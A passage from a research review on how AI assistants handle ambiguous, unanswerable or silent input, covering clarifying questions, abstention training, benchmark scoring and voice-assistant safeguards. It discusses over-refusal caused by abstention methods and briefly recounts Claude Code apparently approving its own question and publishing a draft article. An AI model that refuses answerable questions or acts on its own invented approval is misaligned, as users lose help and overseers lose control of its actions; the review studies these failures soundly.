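Su and Cardie did not train any models, so their study does not test this explanation. Other researchers have changed the reward. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the replies that lead to better conversations. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) starts from a score for the whole conversation:

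reward = coverage of the needed information − λ × number of turns

The score is coverage minus a penalty of λ for each turn. Suppose coverage is 0.5 after one turn and 0.9 after three. With λ = 0.05, the longer conversation scores 0.75 and the shorter one 0.45. With λ = 0.25, the shorter conversation scores higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.15. Because a score given only at the end doesn't show which question helped, the method also rewards each question for the new information it brings out, up to a limit.

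Training of this kind can change behaviour a great deal. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when a question is likely to be valuable. The resulting agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of vague and complete instructions together, so it was not just asking every time.

The effect on answers can be smaller. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trained two models on ambiguous questions about images, partly by showing them pairs of better and worse replies. When the trained models could ask a question and receive an answer, they scored 5.70 and 5.99 points higher on accuracy than the original models. In *AQuA* (2026), two small trained models answered 80% and 73% of highly ambiguous image questions correctly after a single hint. GPT-5 wrote those hints to resolve the ambiguity, and real users may be less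 helpful.

These experiments show that models can learn to ask when trained with a different reward, but they do not prove that the usual reward makes models guess. The original models may instead guess because their training included too few examples of good questions.

Instead of asking or guessing, a model can answer several readings at once. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible readings in one reply, each with its own answer. The reward favoured covering every valid reading of an ambiguous request and penalised extra readings of a clear one. The models covered more valid answers than the comparison methods. This approach suits a question like "Who played Annie?" but not a command like "cancel the meeting", because an agent cannot cancel each possible meeting and let the user choose afterwards.

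### The case for guessing

People leave a lot unsaid because they expect others to fill it in. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked a question when a partner's wording was ambiguous. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, a way to keep the conversation short, and the study identified only one case in which it caused trouble later. When people did ask, they typically acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. An assistant could do the same when an action is easy to undo, such as turning on a lamp, but not when it is permanent, such as deleting a file.

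People judge what they can leave out less reliably when they are talking to a machine. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that when a user omits a detail that seems obvious, the assistant may be left with several reasonable readings. But asking about all of them would be tiresome, and users cannot always answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore trains coding agents to consider both how much a missing detail affects the result and whether the user is likely to know it.

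People do not seem to mind a few good questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying earphones. For half of them, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation. These participants were more satisfied and felt better understood than the others. But the researchers had screened the questions for relevance, and each person did only three tasks, so the study cannot show how people would feel about frequent or pointless questions.

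It did find an unexpected drawback. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
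| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose partly because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, whereas the other group received options chosen at random and had more reason to ask for changes. The share of faults that people pointed out fell from 38% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

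More worryingly, people who answered the assistant's questions pointed out only 23% of the faults in the parts of the recommendation it had asked about, compared with 37% in the parts no question had covered. After discussing how to install the lock, they were less likely to notice that it would arrive too late.

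## Can models be taught to abstain when the evidence is too thin?

A clarifying question helps only if the user can supply what is missing. When nobody can, the assistant should abstain. Instructions and training can both make models abstain more often, but usually also make them refuse some questions they could have answered.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore scores better on average than abstaining or asking a clarifying question, however unlikely it is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team checked gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for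 guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

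The team proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). Here p is the model's chance of being right:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which does not fit its own formula, and the 2026 paper gives 3.)

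| Chance of being right | Answering, usual scoring | Answering, errors cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Stating the target in the question lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when someone asks about a drug dose.

The 2026 paper also tests how scoring affects whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives results for questions that did not mention a scoring rule. The error rates come from subtracting the study's rounded scores.

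| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

The check removed more errors than correct answers for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, using the two answers improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The experiment did not train any models, so it does not show that new scoring rules would make models guess less. Kalai and colleagues also point out that real users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be.

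### Would models respond to better scoring?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewarding abstention cannot solve the problem, because a language model has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding". On this view, the model learns to produce "I don't know" in certain contexts, as it would any other phrase, and will keep inventing content in unfamiliar ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, detect internally when a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. A reward for abstaining could therefore build on this detection, at least when the missing evidence is a fact left out of a written problem.

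A more practical worry is that models may ignore the stated target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), from November, found that raising the target barely changed how often open models abstained. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test did abstain more at higher targets, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

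The most direct approach is to train models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches a model to use this target when deciding whether to answer or abstain. It also notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour for different targets, so such training can be difficult.

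A simpler method is to give the model a fixed reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too large, training favors abstaining over answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work reporting that reinforcement learning can produce a model that always abstains.

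### Questions with no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions to test whether models abstain when they should. The questions cover six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
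- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not give the dog's weight. For three of the datasets, the team took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, so the input resembles a failed upload.

The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of clinical dialogues. Increasing model size barely helped, even from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in Llama models.

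Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models' reasoning text often included doubts about the answer, but the final answer was still definite.

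The team also followed one open model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could check. This fits the incentive argument, because such training rewards correct answers but not noticing that a question has none.

Two pairs of models is a small sample, and all the models in the study are now old. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) found a similar weakness in seven reasoning models. They wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, even though they could have stopped as soon as they noticed that information was missing. The paper also found that rewarding efficient reasoning improves abstention.

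All of these tests contain a question, so they are only indirect evidence of how models handle input with no request. A model can notice that a dog's weight is missing by comparing what the user wants with what the user has supplied, but it can't make that comparison for a silent clip or an empty message. A model could therefore score well on AbstentionBench and still invent a request when given silence.

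### Training on a single example

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show that a small amount of training can change this behaviour. Qwen3 reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt told them to answer answerable questions and abstain on unanswerable ones. Li and Gu then trained the models to behave the same way without the instruction.

The training used one problem, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem does not give the initial rate. At each of ten steps, the model wrote 32 answers without the instruction. A frozen copy of the model, which did have the instruction, then gave its own probabilities for each token of those answers. Training reduced the difference between the two:

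difference = sum over possible tokens of P(model) × log(P(model) / P(copy))

Suppose the model can either invent a rate or abstain, and it gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the copy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is 0.9 × ln(3) + 0.1 × ln(1/7) = 0.79, and it would fall to zero if the model matched the copy. Calculating it doesn't require a correct answer or a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

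Li and Gu tested the trained models on 744 other questions, 404 of them unanswerable. They also trained each model on a larger set of 1,120 problems for comparison.

| Model | Measure | Original model | With the instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unanswerable questions declined | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answerable questions declined | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
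| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions declined | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unanswerable questions declined | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answerable questions declined | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem led to about 46 more correct abstentions than the instruction did, but also about nine more needless ones. The smallest model did better with the instruction.

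The training seems to have changed how the model responds to missing information, but not its ability to detect it. Before training, Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that information was missing for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still answered 42.7% of those. After training, it answered only 4.5%. A classifier that read the model's internal activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. This is good evidence against the claim that models cannot detect missing grounding.

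However, the payphone problem may have been a lucky choice. Li and Gu propose a rule for picking a training example, and it ranks this one 541st out of 599. When they trained the model on four examples from the top and middle of the ranking, overall accuracy was 81.7% to 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 81.9% for the instruction alone. With those four, the model also abstained needlessly on 2.9% to 6.8% of answerable questions. A developer who used a different example might gain little over a simple instruction.

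Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of invented requests. The training prompt asked the model to answer "a general question" but did not include one. The original model made up a topic, whereas the copy with the instruction abstained. Training on this prompt raised abstention on the unanswerable test questions from 47.0% to 76.2%, and the model abstained needlessly on only 0.6% of the answerable ones. Training the model not to invent a missing question apparently also made it less likely to invent missing facts. Li and Gu did not test whether the training also stops a model from inventing requests when it receives silence or an empty turn, which would be more useful to know for a voice assistant.

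### When a recording does not contain the answer

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) examined abstention in both main designs for voice assistants. The end-to-end model was Qwen2-Audio, and in the cascaded system Whisper medium transcribed the audio and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript. Each system received a recording of a passage and a written question about it. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other permitted abstention by telling the system to use only the audio and to say so if the audio did not contain the information.

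The team first assembled 100 questions about synthetic speech, 40 of them unanswerable. A language model generated most of them, including all the unanswerable ones, and annotators checked its questions. The team then used 376 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose unanswerable questions are meant to look answerable. These questions were about recordings of 40 human readers, and 235 of them had no answer in the recording. The arrows show the effect of permitting models to abstain.

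| Recordings | System | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | End-to-end | 92.5% → 17.5% | 6.7% → 61.7% |
| Synthetic | Cascaded | 62.5% → 2.5% | 0.0% → 6.7% |
| Human | End-to-end | 94.0% → 69.8% | 0.0% → 0.7% |
| Human | Cascaded | 87.2% → 67.7% | 0.7% → 11.3% |

The cascade looked far better on the synthetic recordings. Its transcripts evidently contained enough information for a language model to abstain correctly, so the end-to-end model's errors seemed to come from reasoning rather than speech recognition. With human speech, however, the two systems answered unanswerable questions about equally often, and the cascade declined more of the answerable ones.

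The two sets differ in their questions as well as their voices. To separate the effects, the team asked 214 of the SQuAD questions about both a synthetic and a human recording of the same passage. With permission to abstain, the cascade answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions about synthetic speech and 65.9% of the same questions about human speech. The end-to-end model answered 78.6% and 72.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cascade therefore did well in the first test mainly because synthetic speech is easy to transcribe. The end-to-end model probably benefited from easier questions, though the two sets also differed in their passages and the length of their recordings.

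Whisper made more mistakes with the human voices, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey", but it is less clear why a worse transcript would make the language model answer more of the unanswerable questions. When names are already garbled, the model may treat a question about something absent from the passage as another transcription error, though the study does not test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a cascade only with synthetic voices could badly overestimate how well it abstains.

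The exact rates may not apply to other systems. Both systems use small Qwen models, the 214 paired questions involve only one synthetic speech system, and the human speakers read English text aloud. The team also tried only one way of giving permission to abstain. All the questions were in text, so the study did not test whether a system invents a request from the audio.

### Can software catch the error before the user hears it?

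A model that invents its answer might invent a different one each time. Nesterenko and colleagues tested this by sampling ten replies from Qwen2-Audio for each question and measuring their semantic entropy, which is higher when the replies differ more in meaning. It is zero if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers.

Repeated sampling failed to reveal the errors. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, the model gave the same verdict in all ten samples, either answering every time or never answering. Sampling can expose an error only if the model is uncertain and its answers vary, but the team reports that the model kept inventing the same answer.

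The team also trained a probe that reads Qwen2-Audio's activations after the model has processed the recording and the question but before it writes anything. The probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.773 for predicting which unanswerable questions the model would answer. This means that if we pick at random one question the model answered and one it didn't, the probe has a 77.3% chance of scoring the answered one higher. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.506.

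The model tended to leave only 25 of the 235 questions unanswered. The probe's AUROC of 0.773 means that when each of these 25 is paired with each of the other 210, the probe ranks about 4,060 of the 5,250 pairs correctly. The estimate is uncertain because one group has only 25 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 0.671 to 0.863. The team also tried 16 versions of the probe and reported the best, so 0.773 is probably somewhat too high.

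A bigger problem is that the team trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, so how it would score answerable ones is unknown. It may have learned to detect that the model is about to answer, even when the recording contains the answer and the model should give it. If so, blocking every question with a high score would also block many good answers. Before using the probe as a safeguard, a developer would need to measure how many errors and how many good answers it blocks at each threshold.

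Sampling failed here, which seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' results, where comparing just two answers prevented many errors. The difference is probably due to the kinds of questions asked. A model asked for an obscure date it hasn't learned may give a different one each time, whereas a passage often contains one plausible wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly. Invented requests could vary or repeat. The text Whisper invents often changes between runs, but a stock phrase such as "thank you" could easily come out the same every time.

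### Sounds with no valid option

*AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tested audio models on multiple-choice questions that had no valid answer. It took ordinary questions, such as which animal is making a sound, and made them unanswerable in one of three ways: removing the correct option, replacing all the options with ones of the wrong kind (such as emotions for a question about an instrument), or asking about something the sound could not reveal, such as the colour of a barking dog. The model could still choose "None of the above" or a similar option. A question counted only if the model had answered the original version correctly, so the scores should not simply reflect a failure to recognise the sounds.

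Models did worst when the correct option was removed. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 96.4% of the animal sounds in the original questions, but chose "None of the above" only 20.5% of the time when the right animal was missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 55.3% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio 51.0%.

Kuan and Lee report that every model improved when instructed to choose "None of the above" if no option was right. They also asked three models to reason step by step about whether the question was answerable. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions about animal sounds that each model handled correctly, before and after this change.

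| Model | Correct option removed | Options of the wrong kind | Sound cannot reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.5% → 59.1% | 83.6% → 91.6% | 86.5% → 89.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.7% → 31.9% | 0.4% → 35.8% | 0.7% → 35.1% |
| BALSa-MA | 74.9% → 96.9% | 90.2% → 97.8% | 79.5% → 88.9% |

These are large gains, but the models might also have started choosing "None of the above" when a correct option was available. We cannot tell how much of this over-refusal occurred. The published results list the same scores for answerable questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, so they do not seem to include a new test of those questions. The format also makes abstaining easier by listing it as an option, which a voice assistant does not have.

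Asking these models to reason step by step helped them, but reasoning training made the models in AbstentionBench worse at abstaining. These results are compatible because Kuan and Lee told their models to reason about whether the question had an answer, while reasoning training mostly rewards finding an answer.

### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

The next table compares the methods by the errors they prevented and the over-refusal they caused, in percentage points. The first five rows use separate groups of unanswerable and answerable questions. The GPT-5 row gives shares of all SimpleQA questions and counts lost correct answers as over-refusal.

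| Method | System and test | Errors prevented | Over-refusal caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Qwen2-Audio, human speech | 24.2 | 0.7 |
| Instruction | Cascade, human speech | 19.5 | 10.6 |
| Instruction | Qwen2-Audio, synthetic speech | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Instruction | Qwen3-4B, text | 27.8 | 0.6 |
| Training on one problem | Qwen3-4B, text | 39.1 | 3.2 |
| Comparing two samples | GPT-5, factual questions | 30 | 7 |
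| Comparing ten samples | Qwen2-Audio, human speech | Detection no better than chance | Not measured |
| Probe | Qwen2-Audio, human speech | Not measured (AUROC 0.773) | Not measured |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Qwen3-4B, where training prevented more errors than the instruction but caused more over-refusal. Ahmed and colleagues also found that, with images, over-refusal varied widely between training runs of the same model.

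Whether a method is worth using depends on how often the evidence is too thin. Suppose it prevents errors on a share e of unanswerable questions and causes needless refusals on a share r of answerable ones. If an error costs L times as much as a needless refusal, the method pays off when the share of unanswerable questions is above:

r / (r + L × e)

An instruction allowing the cascade to abstain prevented errors on 19.5% of unanswerable questions and added refusals on 10.6% of answerable ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the instruction helps overall only when more than 0.106 / (0.106 + 0.195) = 35% of questions are unanswerable. The table gives this break-even point for three choices.

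| Choice | Equal costs | An error costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for Qwen2-Audio, human speech | 3% | 1% |
| Instruction for the cascade, human speech | 35% | 15% |
| Training Qwen3-4B on one problem instead of giving it the instruction | 19% | 7% |

Developers should try an instruction first, since it takes only one or two sentences and is easy to remove. But the same kind of instruction barely hurts one voice system's performance on answerable questions and hurts the other's considerably, so they should test it on those questions too. Training makes more sense where unanswerable questions are common or errors could do serious harm, as with an agent that can delete files.

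## What should an assistant do with input that may carry no request?

Abstaining is one of several ways an assistant can respond to a muffled or empty recording. The table lists five, with the problem each causes the user when it is the wrong choice.

| Response | Example | Cost when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | No reply | A real request goes unanswered, and the user may not know why |
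| Report the problem | "No sound reached me" | An interruption, if nobody was addressing the assistant |
| Ask an open question | "What would you like me to do?" | An interruption, or having to repeat a request that was clear |
| State a guess and wait | "Shall I set a timer?" | An interruption, and the user may approve a wrong guess |
| Act | Sets the timer | The user has to undo the action, if that is possible |

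An assistant can reasonably report that it heard nothing when someone has just pressed a record button or attached a file, because that person is waiting for a result. A living-room speaker that did this every ten minutes would be maddening.

### A rule for choosing

A simple rule compares acting, asking and staying silent. Let p be the probability that the assistant's guessed request is real, and let carrying out a real request be worth 1. L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c is the inconvenience to the user of being asked.

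value of acting = p − (1 − p)L

value of asking = p − c

value of silence = 0

Asking brings the same benefit as acting, without the risk of a wrong action, but every question carries a penalty of c. The table shows three made-up cases with c = 0.3.

| Guessed request | p | L | Acting | Asking | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | Act |
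| Delete a folder | 0.6 | 10 | −3.40 | 0.30 | 0 | Ask |
| Turn on a lamp, but the voice probably came from the television | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.43 | −0.25 | 0 | Stay silent |

In general, asking beats silence when p is greater than c, and acting beats asking when (1 − p)L is less than c. The assistant should therefore ask about the folder whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.97, but about the lamp only when p is between 0.3 and 0.4. Developers can also lower L. If deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for a month, L might fall from 10 to 0.5, and the assistant could delete the folder without asking.

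The rule assumes that the user answers the question, that the answer is right and that silence does no harm. The last assumption is often false. If ignoring a real request does extra harm s, silence is worth −ps, and asking is better than silence when p is above c / (1 + s). For someone who has fallen and is calling for help, s might be 9. The threshold then drops from 0.30 to 0.03, so the assistant should ask even when p is only 0.05.

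The rule also assumes that a question checks only one guess, although an open question can recover any request. In the earlier example of a muted microphone after a tap on the record button, the probabilities were 0.72 for a timer, 0.18 for a dashboard and 0.10 for no request. With L = 0.5, setting the timer is worth 0.58 and asking "Did you want a timer?" is worth 0.42. Asking "What would you like?" is worth 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, because it works for either request.

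The margin is narrow. If L were 0.4, setting the timer would be the better choice under the rule, and the assistant would act on a silent clip. To prevent this, a developer has to add a separate condition that the input itself must contain some evidence of the request.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the assistant's estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. Without the tap, the timer request in that example had a probability of 0.08, so setting the timer was worth −0.38. A system with no way to answer "no request" raised that probability to 0.80, which made the same action look worth 0.70. Real systems make this kind of error, such as when Whisper writes invented text with high confidence.

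Developers can check the estimates by collecting cases where the system put p near 0.8 and counting how many of the requests were real. They should count separately for silence, for noise and for different kinds of speaker, because estimates can be right on average but wrong for each group. Probes that read a model's internal activations might improve the estimates, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace this check.

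### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's prompting guide for its realtime voice models has the most specific advice. It warns that voice agents "tend to respond by default", and recommends giving the model an alternative, a tool called `wait_for_user` that does nothing except end the turn without a spoken reply. The model calls it when the latest audio is silence, noise, hold music, a television or speech meant for someone else. The guide also tells the model not to add remarks such as "I'm here" or "Take your time".

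When someone is clearly addressing the assistant but the words are unintelligible, the model should instead ask the person to repeat them, and should not guess, call tools or reason about what the words might have been. In the guide's example, a caller says "Check order three one-" and the audio cuts off. The model should ask for the number digit by digit, not look up order 31. The ban on reasoning makes sense because thinking longer about an unclear clip cannot recover missing sound and gives the model more opportunity to fill the gap with expected words.

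The sample instructions for these two rules conflict when a microphone is muted. One lists silence as a reason to wait without speaking, while the other lists "silent" audio as unclear and tells the model to ask for clarification. The guide itself warns that conflicting instructions cause problems. For an always-listening assistant, it is better to delete "silent" from the second list. An app with a record button should probably tell the user that no sound arrived instead of waiting silently.

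For tools, the guide's defaults become stricter as mistakes become more expensive:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Low-risk lookup | Go ahead once the intent and the required details are clear |
| Lookup that needs an exact identifier | Confirm the identifier first |
| Message to another person | Show a draft or summary before sending |
| Change to an account | Confirm first |
| Purchase, cancellation or payment | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence |
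| Irreversible or high-impact action | Get explicit confirmation, and offer to escalate where appropriate |

This amounts to sorting actions by L, which is sensible. But the same guide's advice for an older model, gpt-realtime-1.5, includes a sample instruction to call tools without any confirmation and "Be proactive", meant to stop the model from asking permission for obvious steps. The sample makes no exception for payments, so anyone who copied it into an agent that can spend money would remove the safeguard.

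OpenAI's newer GPT-Live takes a more cautious approach. Its voice model handles the conversation and hands the work to a second model. According to OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, the voice model should not hand anything over while it still needs a brief clarification, and the developer's application checks permissions and confirmations before it carries out an action. Under OpenAI's guide to this handover, the application is also responsible for tracking the task. A voice model that misunderstands a cough can therefore reply wrongly, but it cannot approve a payment by itself.

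The main document on uncertain intent is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI added a principle in September 2025 that agents should act only within a scope agreed with the user and should prefer reversible actions, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate.

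OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to them. That could encourage models to guess more. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that limits this by saying the model should not treat its prediction of a user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". The passage was not written for silent clips, since the Spec's example is someone who might come to regret an angry email, but it fits them well because a user has not asked for a dashboard even if a model correctly predicts that they will want one.

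The new Spec also has a section on memory and past conversations. By Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. The revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. That is reasonable when a person does the overriding, but if a model mistakes its own words for the user's, as Claude Code appears to have done, it could treat an invented "don't bother checking with me" as a real instruction from the user.

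Neither of OpenAI's voice guides covers failed uploads. The closest guidance is probably the Spec's August 2026 update, which clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, according to the OpenAI release notes. A question about an X-ray that never arrived rests on a false premise, but the notes do not mention attachments.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, tells Claude to interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, whereas someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content rewritten. This guidance is about interpreting actual requests, but inferring any specific task from a silent clip would also be too liberal a reading.

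Google's guide to its voice interface describes settings such as the detector's sensitivity, the wait after a pause and proactive audio. A setting is easier to test than a sentence in a prompt, because the developer can change one number and rerun the same recordings. OpenAI's prompt instructions can express finer distinctions, such as between a television and a mumbling caller, but they work only if the model follows them. Mowshowitz describes a similar difference between the Model Spec, which sets out rules of action, and Claude's constitution, which emphasises character.

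All these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer should read the documents as a list of behaviours to test.

### Safeguards around the model

A tool such as `wait_for_user` lets a model answer "no request", which removes the cause of the inflated 0.80 in the timer example. Calls to the tool also leave a record, so a developer can listen to a sample of the clips that led to one and count how many contained a real request. OpenAI recommends the tool but doesn't say how often models use it correctly. The most similar tests suggest that offering the option is not enough, since audio models often failed to choose "None of the above" when the right answer was missing.

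The software can check that an attachment arrived without any judgement from the model. It can confirm that the file exists, is not empty and opens correctly, and only then tell the model that something is attached. The order matters because the line "Number of attachments: 1" was enough to make chat apps describe images that were not there. For sound, the software can check whether a recording contains only zeros, which a muted microphone often produces and a whisper does not. These checks would miss a wrong file, such as another patient's X-ray. Researchers have tested what happens without the checks, but the studies of missing images did not measure how many errors such a check prevents in a working product.

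Showing the transcript before acting would have let the Antigravity user reject the dashboard before the agent wrote any plans. But in an end-to-end model, the displayed text may not match how the model interpreted the audio, so it is safer to show or say what the model is about to do. OpenAI's voice guide recommends doing this, and stating the main consequence, before any action that changes something, as in "you want me to charge the card on file $248.16". For order numbers and similar identifiers, it recommends reading back each digit separately, because an error is harder to hear in a number read as a whole. If the caller corrects one digit, the model should repeat the entire number. The guide gives examples of these exchanges but no error rates.

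Recording where each instruction came from is the most direct protection against a model that answers its own questions. Suppose an agent asks whether to publish an article. The software stores the proposed action and carries it out only after a key press, a tap or new speech from the user. Text that the model writes cannot trigger the action, even if it is labelled as the user's. This would have stopped Claude Code from publishing the draft article on the basis of its own approval, and it fits OpenAI's advice to keep confirmations in the application. Anthropic's notices to Claude Code are a weaker measure because they work only if the model follows them. There are no public figures on how well either method works.

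Recording the source of an input works less well for voice, because a microphone also picks up people who are not talking to the device. The Echo in Portland received real speech after each of its questions, so that input would have passed this check. For a payment or a message to someone else, a tap on a phone is better evidence of what the user wants than a word that sounded like "right".

### Quiet, halting and accented speech

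Any stricter check on whether someone spoke will also reject some people who did. The evidence is fairly strong for quiet speech. In the test with whispered messages, adding a voice activity detector made Whisper's error rate about five times as high. The test had only one speaker, but the cause is clear, because the recogniser cannot transcribe sound it never receives.

The evidence on halting speech is less direct. In the recordings Koenecke and colleagues studied, those of people with aphasia contained a much larger share of voiceless time than the others, so a timer that ends the turn after a short silence would probably cut these speakers off more often. The researchers did not test such timers, so we cannot say how many requests would be lost.

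Neither study resolves the question for accents. OpenAI's guide describes a different risk, that a model may switch languages in response to an accent, a filler sound or a single foreign word. It advises developers to keep language and accent separate in their instructions and to have the model ask when it is unclear which language the user wants.

A low average miss rate can hide harm to a minority of users. Suppose a device misses 5% of requests from most people and 30% from people with quiet voices, who make up one user in 20. The overall rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, which looks acceptable. But at 20 requests a day, someone with a quiet voice has to repeat six, while most people repeat one.

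Strict instructions can have the same effect as a strict detector. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to treat audio as unclear if it is "unsure of the exact words the user said". That is right for an account number, but if the assistant applies it to every request, someone with slurred speech could be unable to turn on a lamp, even when the assistant is 90% sure of the request and a mistake would do almost no harm. By the rule above, acting on that request is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.60. The developer should require exact words only for identifiers and for actions that are hard to undo.

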